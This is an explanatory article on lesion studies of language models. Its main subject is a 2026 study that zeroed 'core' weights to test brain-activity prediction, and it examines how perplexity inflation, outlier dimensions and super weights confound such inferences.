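# Perplexity inflation as a confound in lesion studies of neural networks

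## What a lesion study of a neural network measures

In a lesion study, researchers disable part of a system and infer what that part did from what goes wrong. Neurologists have long reasoned this way about injured brains. The method is far easier to apply to artificial neural networks, because an experimenter can set any of the network's internal numbers to zero, run the damaged copy beside the intact one, and undo the change afterwards. Researchers use "lesion" and "ablation" interchangeably for this operation.

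Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, and some lesions can multiply it many times over. A model with such high perplexity does poorly at almost everything, so its failure on a particular test may reveal little about the disabled part. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which used lesioned models to predict brain activity, lists perplexity inflation among its limitations and calls it a confound.

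### Parameters, units, layers and embeddings

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *N-gram Language Models*). In practice, most models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Today's large language models are mostly transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of similar layers.

A transformer first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer then computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. An attention block, made up of parallel "heads", brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block (often "MLP") works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The vector at any stage is the model's hidden state. Researchers who extract it for another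 use usually call it an embedding. LLaMA2-7B, one of six models that Cui and colleagues lesioned, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

Such a model contains parameters and units. Parameters are the weights on the connections between units. They are set during training and then stay the same for every input; LLaMA2-7B has about seven billion. Units, or neurons, hold values that the model computes anew for each input. A lesion can target either. A square weight matrix that maps one hidden state of 4,096 numbers onto another contains almost 17 million parameters. Silencing one unit disables thousands of these at once, whereas zeroing one parameter removes a single connection and leaves the units at both ends active.

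### Choosing, disabling, comparing

The experimenter starts by choosing what to remove. The choice may follow the network's layout (one attention head, one whole layer) or a score that estimates how much each parameter matters for some task. The next step is to disable the chosen set. For parameters this nearly always means setting them to zero. For units there are alternatives, and Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, sort the common ones: replace the unit's value with zero, with its average over many inputs ("mean ablation"), or with the value it took on some other, randomly drawn input ("resample ablation"). Last comes the comparison with the intact model on the same test:

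Δ = P(lesioned model) − P(intact model)

Here P is the performance measure the experimenter chose. Li and Janson measure error, so a larger Δ means more damage. Other studies use accuracy on a grammar test, or brain predictivity, which is the correlation between recorded brain activity and the activity that a fitted linear map predicts from the model's embeddings.

A large Δ shows that the intact model relied on the chosen part for the test in question, but not what that part does. The psychologist Richard Gregory explained this problem using a radio, in an interview recorded for Web of Stories. Removing a component may make the radio howl, but that doesn't mean the component was a howl suppressor. The radio without it is a different system, in which the remaining parts work in new surroundings, and this new system produces the howl. Gregory was criticizing neurologists' habit of reading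 a symptom as the release of whatever the missing tissue had held in check. He granted that functions have rough locations in the brain, but he objected to deducing what each part does from the results of cutting it out.

Li and Janson put a similar worry in measurable form. They distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can do damage. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers needed. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later layers either treat the input as a different input or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training and produce nonsense. Only the damage from deletion reflects what the component contributed.

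To separate the effect of deletion from that of spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement value that does the least damage, which they call optimal ablation. A constant carries no information about the input, so it deletes as much as zero does. If zeroing does more damage than the best constant, the excess must come from spoofing. They ran the comparison on GPT-2-small, an early and small transformer, using sentences in which the model has to name a recipient. For example, Mary and John go to a shop, Mary gives away an apple, and the model has to supply "John". For the median attention head or feed-forward block, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zeroing, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling.

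So on this task, for a typical component, close to nine tenths of the importance that a zeroing experiment would have measured was an artefact of setting its output to zero. This result comes from one task in one small model, and the experiment replaced the outputs of whole components. The figures don't transfer directly to lesions of scattered individual weights, because the units those weights feed still vary with the input. The same concern applies, however, because zeroing a weight also sends later layers values that they never received in training.

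### Loss and perplexity

To tell whether a lesion has damaged a model in general, one needs a measure of general ability. For language models the usual choice is the loss on text that the model did not see in training. At each position one takes the probability that the model gave to the token which actually came next, takes the natural logarithm, and flips the sign. The loss is the average of these numbers over all N tokens:

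loss = −(1/N) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token N)]

Each probability is conditional on the tokens before it. The unit is the nat, which simply records that the logarithm is the natural one. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, as Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it:

perplexity = exp(loss)

Lower is better for both loss and perplexity. Suppose a model has to predict three tokens and gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. Their average, the loss, is 1.386 nats, and the perplexity is exp(1.386) = 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

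If a lesion then lowers the third probability to one in a million and leaves the other two unchanged, the third negative logarithm becomes 13.816, the loss 5.298 and the perplexity 200. The perplexity has risen fiftyfold, although the model predicts two of the three tokens exactly as well as before. A different lesion might lower all three probabilities to 1 in 200, which also gives a perplexity of 200 but makes the model worse on every token. Because perplexity is an average over tokens, it cannot distinguish a severe failure on one token from a milder decline on all of them.

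Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, it also makes the effect of a lesion look larger than the change in loss. A rise in perplexity from 4 to 200 is an increase of 3.9 nats in loss, and every further nat multiplies the perplexity by about 2.7, so the loss is usually the better scale for comparing lesions. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000, or a loss of 10.8 nats. A lesioned model with a higher perplexity than this is doing worse than uniform guessing, which is possible only if it puts high probability on wrong tokens.

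Loss may not fully capture competence, meaning how well the model does its general task. Jurafsky and Martin describe perplexity as the standard *intrinsic* measure for language models, one that judges the model apart from any application, and they warn that only a test within an application shows whether a change helps there. They add that the test text should resemble the text on which people will use the model. This matters for lesion studies that cover several languages, because a lesion that ruined a model's French could leave its loss on English text almost unchanged. Perplexities cannot be compared between models that split text into different tokens, but this is not a problem when each lesioned model is compared with its own intact version.

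### Specific effects and specific structure

Authors of lesion studies want to show that their lesions did something specific, and the word covers two different findings.

A lesion has a specific effect if it harms function X more than expected from its general damage, but harms function Y only slightly. If a model loses most of its French grammar after a lesion and hardly any of its English, the effect looks specific to French. Cui and colleagues looked for such effects with lesions aimed at single languages.

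A lesion study can also measure the loss of specific structure. For example, the embeddings of Chinese, English and French words may form three separate clusters in an intact multilingual model, and a lesion may wipe these clusters out. The lost structure is language-specific, but the lesion may still have hurt all three languages to the same degree.

If a lesion erases the separation between a model's language clusters, that alone doesn't show that the lesioned parameters keep languages separate. A model so badly damaged that it produces nearly the same vector for every input would also lose its language clusters, along with any clusters it had for topic, tense or sentence length. To treat the loss as evidence of a specific effect, one would have to show that other kinds of structure survived the same lesion. Conversely, a lesion may hurt French far more than English and still leave the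 French and English clusters as far apart as before, because the vectors within a cluster can become useless without the cluster moving towards its neighbours.

### Two paths from a lesion to a worse result

Say that a lesion has lowered some outcome, and that the experimenter would like to credit the drop to a particular feature, such as the model's representation of sentence structure. There are two routes by which the drop could have come about:

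```
lesion ──> lost feature ─────> worse outcome
lesion ──> lost competence ──> worse outcome
```

On the upper path, the outcome suffers because it depended on the feature that the lesion removed. On the lower path, it suffers because the lesion left the model unable to process text properly. An extension of Gregory's radio example illustrates the lower path. If someone removes the radio's power supply, it stops receiving speech, but it also stops receiving music. Anyone who tested the radio only on speech programmes could truthfully report that removing a single component had abolished speech reception, but they would have learned nothing about how radios handle speech.

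A lesion can worsen the outcome by removing a feature the outcome depends on or by reducing the model's competence, so the drop alone doesn't show which was responsible. The two explanations make different predictions about other lesions. If only the loss of competence matters, any two lesions that reduce competence equally should lower the outcome equally, whichever parameters they remove. If the feature matters in its own right, a lesion that removes it should lower the outcome more than a lesion that reduces competence equally but spares the feature.

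In strict causal terms, "confound" is an odd name for the lower path. A confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the severity of the illness influences both who takes the drug and who dies, so a harmless drug can look deadly. In a lesion study, the experimenter chooses which parameters to zero, and competence falls as a result. Competence is therefore a mediator, a variable that lies on the path between cause and effect.

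Mediation analysis splits a cause's total effect into an indirect part, which passes through a mediator, and a direct part, which does not. *Functional Haplotype of LIPC Induces Triglyceride-Mediated Suppression of HDL-C Levels* applies it to a gene variant (the cause), triglycerides, a type of blood fat (the mediator), and HDL cholesterol (the outcome). The indirect effect is the product of two regression coefficients, one for the link from variant to triglycerides and one for that from triglycerides to HDL. Adding the direct coefficient gives the total effect. In a lesion study, the indirect effect is the part that results from the network's lost competence. But this sum assumes linear relations, which may not hold in a damaged network. The outcome might fall steeply with the first nat of extra loss and then stay flat as damage increases.

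The choice between "confounder" and "mediator" matters because a confounder would put in doubt whether the lesion lowered the outcome at all. With a mediator, the lesion did lower the outcome, so the total effect is real, but it remains open whether the loss of the *feature* lowered it.

"Confound" is defensible for that further claim, where the lost feature is the cause of interest. The lesion removes the feature and also reduces the model's competence, which worsens the outcome by itself. The lost feature and the worse outcome would therefore be associated even if one did not cause the other. Holding competence fixed would remove this misleading association, but it would do so cleanly only if the feature had no influence on competence. A model presumably uses a feature such as sentence structure to predict the next word. If so, losing the feature causes part of the loss in competence, and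 holding competence fixed also removes some of the effect the experimenter wants to find. This is the main objection to lesions matched on performance.

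## The 2026 brain-alignment study and its core lesion

Listening to a story in one's native language activates much the same brain areas whatever the language. These areas, called the language network, lie mainly in the temporal and frontal lobes. The brain may still process Chinese and French differently, because one area could carry out different operations for each. Cui and colleagues investigated this by lesioning multilingual language models. They asked which parameters a model needs for its embeddings to predict brain activity, and whether these are the same for every language.

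### From an audiobook to a correlation

The brain recordings came from a public dataset described in *Le Petit Prince multilingual naturalistic fMRI corpus* (Li, Bhattasali and colleagues, 2022). In a scanner, 112 people listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Of these, 49 heard it in English, 35 in Chinese and 28 in French. The audiobook lasts a little over an hour and a half in each language, and the researchers played it in nine runs of about ten minutes. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Every two seconds the scanner produced an image of the whole brain, divided into small cubes called voxels. The full recording therefore contains nearly 3,000 values for each voxel.

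Cui and colleagues tried to predict these series from six models, two each from the LLaMA2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters each. Meta trained LLaMA2 mostly on English, Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 mainly on English and Chinese, and the French company Mistral puts more weight on European languages. They used the base version of each model, which has learned only to predict the next token, rather than the version tuned for conversation.

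The researchers ran each model on the audiobook's transcript and took each token's embedding from the final layer, computed with up to 512 earlier tokens as context. They averaged the embeddings of all tokens spoken during each two-second scan to get one vector per scan. Then they delayed this series of vectors by four seconds because blood flow lags behind neural activity.

The last step was a regression, which they ran separately for each voxel of each listener. It predicts the voxel's activity as a weighted sum of the coordinates of the delayed embedding:

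predicted activity(t) = w₁ × e₁(t − 4 s) + w₂ × e₂(t − 4 s) + … + w_d × e_d(t − 4 s)

For LLaMA2-7B, d is 4,096. Eight runs of the English audiobook contain about 2,500 scans, fewer than the number of weights, so an ordinary regression could reproduce almost any series without finding a real relationship. Ridge regression counters this by penalising large weights. Cui and colleagues fitted the weights on eight runs, predicted the ninth, and correlated the predicted activity with the recorded activity. They repeated this until each run had served once as the test (nine-fold cross-validation). The average of the nine correlations is the voxel's score, called its brain predictivity.

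The same pipeline ran on the embeddings of lesioned models, apparently with a new regression for each. If a lesion had only shuffled the coordinates of the embedding, the new regression would have found new weights and the correlation would have survived. A lower score therefore means that a linear map can recover less about brain activity from the embeddings than before. The embeddings may still contain more information as very small variations, but using these would require large weights, which the ridge penalty discourages.

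### Choosing the core and zeroing it

To find the core, Cui and colleagues trained copies of each base model a little further, each on novels in one language. They used *Jane Eyre* and *Pride and Prejudice* for English, *L'Étranger* and *Les Misérables* for French, and classics such as *Dream of the Red Chamber* for Chinese. From these training runs they scored each parameter's importance for each language, using its size and how sensitive the loss was to it. They ranked the parameters by the sum of their three scores and set the top 1% to zero. The method builds on *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024), which reported perplexities in the tens of thousands for LLaMA2-7B after parameters were removed from such a core.

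The size of the lesion is somewhat unclear. Cui and colleagues define the core as the top 1% of all parameters, but elsewhere they write that they removed the top 1% *within* the core, which would be a hundred times fewer. They describe the lesion in a figure caption as "uniform 1% parameter removal across layers and components", so the larger number is probably right. In a model with seven billion parameters, that is up to 70 million.

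They took the 1% separately from each component of each layer, such as the matrices of the attention block and those of the feed-forward block, so no layer lost more than its share. This guards against a trivial explanation of a large effect, that the lesion knocked out a single indispensable layer.

But it also means that every layer passes damaged vectors to the next, so the damage has accumulated by the last layer, where the embeddings come from. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2024), in *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity*, found that the middle layers of intact models, not the last, predicted brain activity best on the English part of the same fMRI collection. Reading out every layer of a lesioned model could show whether the middle layers' predictions withstand more damage than the last layer's. Cui and colleagues list their reliance on the final layer as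 a limitation and suggest lesioning layer by layer in future work.

### Four measures of the damage

Cui and colleagues found that the lesion raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard set of English Wikipedia text, from 6.75 to 3,792,672.75. This is equivalent to a rise in loss from 1.9 to 15.1 nats.

Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, so a model that guessed uniformly would have a loss of about 11.9 nats. The lesioned model's loss was 3.2 nats higher, which means that it gave the correct token, on (geometric) average, about 1/25 of the probability that uniform guessing would. The lesion therefore left the model favouring wrong tokens, beyond erasing its knowledge of English. That would fit Li and Janson's spoofing, though the perplexity alone cannot prove it.

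A second measure, the silhouette coefficient, shows how far apart the model keeps its languages. For each word, it compares a, the average distance between the word's embedding and those of other words in the same language, with b, the average distance to the embeddings of words in the nearest other language.

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A model's silhouette coefficient is the average of the coefficients of individual words. A value near 1 means tight, well-separated clusters, and a value near 0 means overlapping ones. In Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 0.4277 to 0.0594. A word with the first value is 43% closer to its own language than to the nearest other one, and a word with the second is only 6% closer. Cui and colleagues also show the collapse in two-dimensional UMAP plots, which flatten high-dimensional data while trying to keep neighbours together. According to their methods section,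 they ran UMAP separately on the intact and lesioned models, so distances in the two plots cannot be directly compared. The silhouette coefficient is better evidence because they computed it in the original space.

They next tested whether the embeddings still contained information about sentences. They averaged the embeddings of all tokens in a sentence and trained a small classifier to predict one of four properties: the sentence's length, the depth of its syntactic tree, the sequence of its top-level constituents, or whether two coordinated clauses had been swapped. Scores fell on all four tasks in all three languages, most of all for the constituents and the swapped clauses.

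Cui and colleagues conclude that the core supports more than surface statistics, and the results justify that conclusion. They are weaker evidence that the lesion was *selective* for grammar, as a figure caption claims, because it also damaged information about sentence length, one of the most superficial properties of a sentence. Drops in accuracy are also hard to compare between tasks. A classifier that guesses will get half of the swapped-clause questions right, but far fewer when it has to pick one of many constituent patterns, so equal drops on the two tasks would not mean equal losses of information.

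Finally, brain predictivity, measured as correlation averaged over the whole brain, was 60.32% lower in the lesioned models than in the intact ones. The drop appeared in nearly all of the models and was largest for English and Chinese listeners, but it was also consistent for French ones. The French recordings came from a different make of scanner than the English and Chinese ones. The intact models had also predicted French listeners less well in several regions, which left less correlation for a lesion to remove.

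The ruined model predicts text worse than blind guessing, yet 40% of its ability to predict a listener's brain activity remains. Some brain activity can be predicted without a language model. When Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier assigned each word a fixed random vector, the vectors still predicted brain activity to some degree. The ruined model's embeddings may retain this sort of information about which word is which, and little else.

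### The inference and the admitted confound

From these results, Cui and colleagues infer that a compact set of parameters is necessary both for keeping languages apart and for predicting brain responses. About the brain, they claim only that whatever the core parameters contribute to the embeddings must be intact for the embeddings to predict cortical responses, not that the cortex runs the same algorithm as a transformer. They put much weight on the fact that structure, linguistic ability and brain predictivity all collapsed together, which they call a "triple collapse". In their view, this ties the features that predict the brain to computations central to representing language.

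The claim of necessity is secure in one sense, because zeroing these parameters lowers brain predictivity. The collapse of all three measures adds less support than it seems to, because the language clusters, sentence classifiers and brain regressions all start from the same final-layer embeddings. If a lesion causes a general breakdown that turns those embeddings into noise, all three measures will get worse, so their agreement does not amount to three independent confirmations.

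In their discussion of limitations, under the heading of capability degradation, Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the lower brain predictivity "could partly reflect global representational corruption" instead of the selective removal of something relevant to the brain. They raise this concern only for the core lesion. Their other lesions, each aimed at a single language, did much less damage to the model overall.

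The 2026 brain-alignment study gives two reasons to doubt that general corruption explains everything. It included a control model with randomly chosen weights removed, and the largest losses of predictivity were in language areas of the brain. According to the study, these make a purely nonspecific explanation less plausible but do not fully resolve the matter.

### The random lesion

A chart in the paper compares the brain predictivity of intact, core-lesioned and randomly lesioned models. Cui and colleagues argue that this comparison separates the effect of removing the core weights from the effect of removing weights in general. That is fair if the random lesion was the same size as the core lesion, but lesions of the same size don't necessarily do equal damage to the model's competence.

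The paper doesn't give the perplexity of the randomly lesioned model, which would be the most useful figure here. If it was close to the intact model's 6.75, the control compared a working model with a broken one, and it would be no surprise that the broken one predicted the brain less well. If it was in the millions, like the core-lesioned model's, the control would be much more convincing, because a model that had lost its competence would have kept its ability to predict the brain.

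The methods section does not mention the random lesion either, so it is unclear whether Cui and colleagues removed 1% at random from each layer and component, as they did for the core, or drew from the whole model at once. They also don't say how many random draws they made. A single draw could be unusually harmful or harmless, depending on whether it included some of the few weights that a model depends on heavily.

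The paper gives no perplexities for Chinese or French text, although it presents the core as shared by all three languages. This omission matters partly because the core was chosen using total scores across the languages. A parameter can have a high total because it matters moderately for all three languages or because it matters a great deal for one. With scores of 9, 0 and 0, it would outrank a parameter that scored 2.9 for each language. The sentence tests and the brain data do point to damage in all three languages, so the core is unlikely to be specific to English. But they don't show how evenly the lesion reduced the models' ability to predict text in each language, which is the measure of competence at issue.

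### Losses in language cortex

Cui and colleagues mapped where the core lesion had lowered brain predictivity. The largest reductions were in the temporal lobe and the inferior frontal cortex, both part of the language network. The researchers reason that an "indiscriminate loss of signal" should have degraded predictions uniformly, so they take this pattern to suggest that the lesion removed features relevant to language comprehension.

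Whether this follows depends on what "uniformly" means. Suppose, in an invented example that does not come from Cui and colleagues, that a broken model loses 60% of its predictivity in every voxel. A voxel in language cortex that the intact model predicted with a correlation of 0.20 drops to 0.08, a loss of 0.12. A voxel elsewhere that started at 0.05 drops to 0.02, a loss of 0.03. The first loss is four times the second, although both voxels lost the same proportion. A map of the losses would show larger values in language cortex simply because the intact model predicted activity there better.

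Cui and colleagues' maps show t-values rather than raw losses. Each t-value is the average loss across listeners divided by its standard error, and the maps leave out voxels that fall short of statistical significance. Mapping losses this way can make uniform damage look even more concentrated. If there are 49 listeners, as in the English group, and their losses have a standard deviation of 0.05 in every voxel, the standard error is 0.05/√49, or about 0.007.

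| Intact correlation | After a 60% loss | Absolute loss | t-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 | about 17 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | about 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.006 | about 0.8 |

The third voxel would be missing from the map, as though the lesion had not affected it. This result depends on the assumption of equal variation. If the variation between listeners shrank in exact proportion to the loss, all three voxels would have the same t-value. That is unlikely, because part of the variation is measurement noise, which doesn't vanish where the signal is weak.

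If a lesioned model predicted nothing anywhere, the loss in each voxel would equal the intact model's correlation there, and the map of losses would be a copy of the intact map. Cui and colleagues report that the intact models predicted best in the language network, particularly in the left temporal lobe. Li and colleagues correlated each listener's brain activity with the average of the other listeners, without using a language model, and found the closest agreement in temporal regions. The story drives brain activity most consistently in these regions, so almost any predictor that follows the story will have its highest correlations there, and those correlations can fall the most.

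The spatial evidence does rule out an equal absolute loss in every voxel. But there was no reason to expect that from a broken model, because a voxel whose correlation starts at 0.05 cannot lose 0.12 unless the correlation becomes negative.

A better test would compare proportional losses. If language cortex lost 80% of its predictivity and other areas only 30%, uniform damage could not explain the difference. The test would have to exclude voxels that the intact model barely predicts, since dividing by a correlation near zero gives meaningless percentages. The reported 60.32% is an average for the whole brain, and Cui and colleagues do not break it down by region.

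An uneven proportional loss would still leave some doubt, because differences in general ability also affect brain prediction more in some regions than in others. In their comparison of 28 intact models, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier found that larger models predicted the brain better, with the greatest gains in the left angular gyrus, the medial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus, and smaller gains in the middle temporal and inferior frontal gyri. This pattern does not match the map of losses after the core lesion, so that map is not simply the reverse of the effect of model size. Still, the comparison shows that differences in size and overall quality can have uneven effects across the cortex without any targeted lesion.

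Stronger evidence comes from a later paper by the same researchers, *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs’ Representations* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier, 2026). They followed a single model, OLMo-2 7B, through ten stages of its training. Early on, the model predicted the two hemispheres about equally well. After about 10 billion tokens, it rather suddenly began to predict the left hemisphere better than the right, at the same stage when it learned to prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones and to write well-formed text. Its scores on arithmetic, reasoning and world knowledge changed differently over training. The researchers found a similar link with grammar in the French and Chinese recordings.

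So when a model acquires grammatical competence, its brain predictivity improves more in the left hemisphere than in the right. A lesion that impaired a model's grammar by damaging the model in general might well reverse this, causing larger losses in the left hemisphere even in proportional terms. This is a conjecture, since damage to a trained model need not reverse the effects of training in order. But it means general incompetence could produce a left-sided, language-like pattern of losses, and one would need to know the pattern for a comparably incompetent model before concluding much from it.

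### The proposed remedies

Cui and colleagues propose two additions to sharpen the test. The first is dose–response lesioning, which means removing varying percentages of the core. Their experiment used only one dose, which already made Qwen2.5-7B predict text worse than a uniform guesser. Smaller lesions might show whether brain predictivity starts to fall while the model can still predict text reasonably well, or only once it no longer can.

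They also propose controls matched on performance, which would hold the overall damage to language modelling constant while varying which parameters the lesion removes. This comparison is needed to distinguish the loss of a particular feature from a general loss of competence.

They did not run either experiment for the paper, which they released in April 2026. As of early October 2026, no revised version, published review or published reply seems to have appeared. Their code and the fMRI recordings are public, so other groups could run both experiments without scanning anyone.

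## Why zeroing one percent of the weights can ruin a language model

Cui and colleagues' core lesion zeroed about 1% of Qwen2.5-7B's weights and multiplied the model's perplexity by more than half a million. This happened partly because they chose the weights whose removal they estimated would raise the loss most, so they in effect designed the lesion to destroy competence. The other reason is that transformers depend so heavily on a few internal values that changing one of them can disrupt every later step of the computation.

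### A score built from the loss

The scoring method comes from *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, by Zhihao Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University, who adapted it from research on pruning (making networks smaller by deleting weights). They define the importance of a weight θ as the change in loss when that weight alone becomes zero:

importance(θ) = |loss with θ = 0 − loss with θ as trained|

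Measuring this directly would mean testing the model once for every weight, or about seven billion times for LLaMA2-7B. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate it with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope, curvature and higher derivatives there. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to the weight (its gradient) and h is the curvature, moving the weight from θ to zero gives

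loss with θ = 0 = loss as trained − g × θ + ½ × h × θ² − …

Keeping only the first-order term leaves

importance(θ) ≈ |g × θ|

A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.02 and a weight of 0.01 with a slope of 1 both score 0.01 nats. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives the slope g for all the weights at once, so estimating the scores takes little more computation than ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B further on Arabic, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese text, and added up each weight's scores across the six languages.

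This formula scores each weight by estimating how much worse the model would predict the next token without it. It includes no measure of grammar, meaning or the brain. If perplexity rises sharply after the highest-scoring weights are removed, that confirms that the score finds weights important for prediction, but it doesn't show that these weights are devoted to language. A weight that the model needs for every kind of input, including computer code and tables of numbers, would also score highly. This creates a difficulty for Cui and colleagues, because they selected weights by their effect on prediction error, which a test of specificity would need to hold constant.

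### Why the estimate fails for large lesions

The first-order estimate is reliable for small changes to a weight, but zeroing a weight is a large change, and a core lesion zeroes up to 70 million weights at once.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, study the same product of gradient g and weight θ. They prove that multiplying each weight by its own factor 1 + ε, where ε is small, changes the loss by the sum of ε × g × θ over all the weights, plus an error that grows with the sum of the squared ε's. Zeroing a weight means setting ε = −1. Zeroing 70 million weights therefore makes the sum of squares 70 million, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee anything.

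The score for each weight is also computed as if all the others stayed in place. Seventy million weights form about 2.5 quadrillion pairs, and the effect of removing both weights in a pair can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Two invented loss functions show how. Each has two weights, a and b, which both equal 1 after training.

| Loss function | Intact | Without a | Without b | Without both |
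|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1 − a × b)² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1 − a)² × (1 − b)² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the upper function, a signal has to pass through both weights in turn, so losing one is as bad as losing both. Either weight is enough on its own with the lower function, so the damage appears only when both are gone. The score doesn't capture either effect because every slope is zero when a = b = 1, and it therefore rates every weight in the table as unimportant.

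Training moves real networks towards flat points of this kind, although the slopes for any particular batch of text are rarely zero, especially when the text is new to the model. Some older pruning methods, such as Optimal Brain Damage, use the curvature h because of this flatness, but calculating it for billions of weights takes a lot of computation.

An experiment by Datta and colleagues, who kept the sign of the score, shows how wrong the estimate can be. To first order, removing weights with large scores should raise the loss if the scores have one sign and lower it if they have the other. They masked each kind in LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B, and performance on programming, arithmetic and common sense collapsed in both cases. They measured accuracy, not loss, so this doesn't strictly contradict the formula, but it would be very strange for a model to predict text better when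 it can no longer do any task. A large score seems to identify a fragile weight even where its sign gives the wrong direction for the effect.

When Datta and colleagues masked about 1,500 weights in LLaMA3.2-3B, or half a millionth of the model, its accuracy fell almost to zero on most of the tests. Masking the same number of weights chosen by value alone or by gradient alone did much less harm. A 1% lesion removes a share of the weights 20,000 times as large. Cui and colleagues used different models and tests, but the comparison suggests that zeroing far fewer than the top-ranked 1% of weights is enough to cause a collapse.

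The damaged models also failed in different ways. When Qwen3-4B was asked how Greg and his three siblings should share 20 dollars, it repeated the name "Greg" over and over after one lesion. After another lesion, it wrote a fluent solution that left Greg out and divided the money by three.

### The core region of LLaMA2

Zhang and colleagues zeroed the top-scoring 3% of each weight matrix in LLaMA2-7B. Perplexity rose from 6.77 to 127,208 on Arabic text and passed 40,000 in all eleven languages with figures in their main results. Zeroing the lowest-scoring 3% left Arabic perplexity at 6.77, and zeroing a random 3% did far less damage than zeroing the top 3%. The score is crude, but it does distinguish essential weights from expendable ones.

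The top-scoring weights clustered in particular rows and columns of the matrices, many of which belong to single coordinates of the hidden state. When Zhang and colleagues disturbed one coordinate at a time across all layers of LLaMA2-13B, disturbing coordinate 2100 or 4743 did far more damage than disturbing any other. The whole model depends heavily on these coordinates, which are called outlier dimensions. In the 7B model, the researchers identified coordinates 1512 and 2533.

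Changing a single weight can ruin a language model. Before each attention block, LLaMA2 rescales the hidden state to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. In layer 1 of the 13B model, Zhang and colleagues reset the weight for coordinate 2100 to 1, its value before training. Perplexity on Chinese text rose from 5.865 to 83,224. Resetting the weights for coordinates 2800 and 4200 had almost no effect. Multiplying the weight for coordinate 2100 by ten raised perplexity to 4,363, less than the reset did, so the trained value was probably below 0.1. If so, training had reduced the size of this coordinate, and the reset undid that reduction.

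Zhang and colleagues tested whether the outlier dimensions cause the whole collapse by removing the highest-scoring rows and columns of LLaMA2-13B, once including the two outlier dimensions and once sparing them. The intact model's perplexity was about 5.9.

| Matrices and number of dimensions removed | Outliers included | Outliers spared |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, 3 | 33,996 | 6.67 |
| Feed-forward, 10 | 524,868 | 45.4 |
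| Attention and feed-forward, 3 | 37,344 | 77.5 |
| Attention and feed-forward, 10 | 465,740 or 62,580 | 513,998 |

The paper reports both numbers in the last row for the same lesion. The smaller one, 62,579.516 in full, is probably a copying error, because it matches the corresponding figure for the 7B model, 62,759.516, except that two digits are swapped. The likelier result is 465,740.

In the feed-forward matrices, the two outlier dimensions account for nearly all the damage from removing three dimensions. But sparing them doesn't protect the model from a larger lesion that includes the attention matrices. The 7B model was even more fragile. Removing three dimensions from both kinds of matrix raised its perplexity to 72,594 when the outliers were removed and 57,308 when they were spared. So a core lesion redesigned to avoid the outlier dimensions might still cause a collapse if it removed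 enough of the other top-scoring weights.

### Massive activations and super weights

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) also found some of the same coordinates by examining the hidden states of LLaMA2-7B as it processed short sentences. These hidden states contain about 40,000 numbers at each layer, with a median size of about 0.2. At most four of the numbers, which the researchers call massive activations, are far larger, with the largest above 2,000. They appear after an early layer, stay nearly constant through most of the network, and occur only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

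In LLaMA2-13B, Sun and colleagues found massive activations in coordinates 2100 and 4743, the same two that Zhang and colleagues identified by damaging the model. For the 7B model, both groups report 2533 but disagree on the other coordinate, which Sun and colleagues give as 1415. Sun and colleagues distinguish massive activations from "outlier features", which are coordinates with moderately large values at many tokens, and found no overlap between the two in either model.

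Setting the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear raised the 13B model's perplexity on WikiText from 4.88 to 5,729. The 7B model's perplexity became too large for the computer to represent, and its average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests fell from 69% to 37%. Guessing would score about 40% on these tests. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations caused no drop in performance.

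In several models, a single weight is the source of a massive activation. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that deleting one weight can raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. They can find such a "super weight" by running the model once and looking for spikes in the inputs and outputs of the feed-forward block's last matrix. Apple, where the research took place, adds in its summary that removing thousands of other outlier weights, some larger than the super weight, does only marginal harm.

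In LLaMA2-7B, the super weight connects neuron 7890 of an early feed-forward block to coordinate 2533 of the hidden state. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, traced how this connection comes to matter:

1. Each token's attention output is a weighted average over that token and the earlier ones. The first token can attend only to itself, so its values escape the averaging and vary more than those of later tokens.
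2. This unusual vector strongly activates neuron 7890, which barely responds to other tokens.
3. Most of the neuron's outgoing weights are close to zero, but a few are large, including the one to coordinate 2533. The activation therefore pours into a handful of coordinates.
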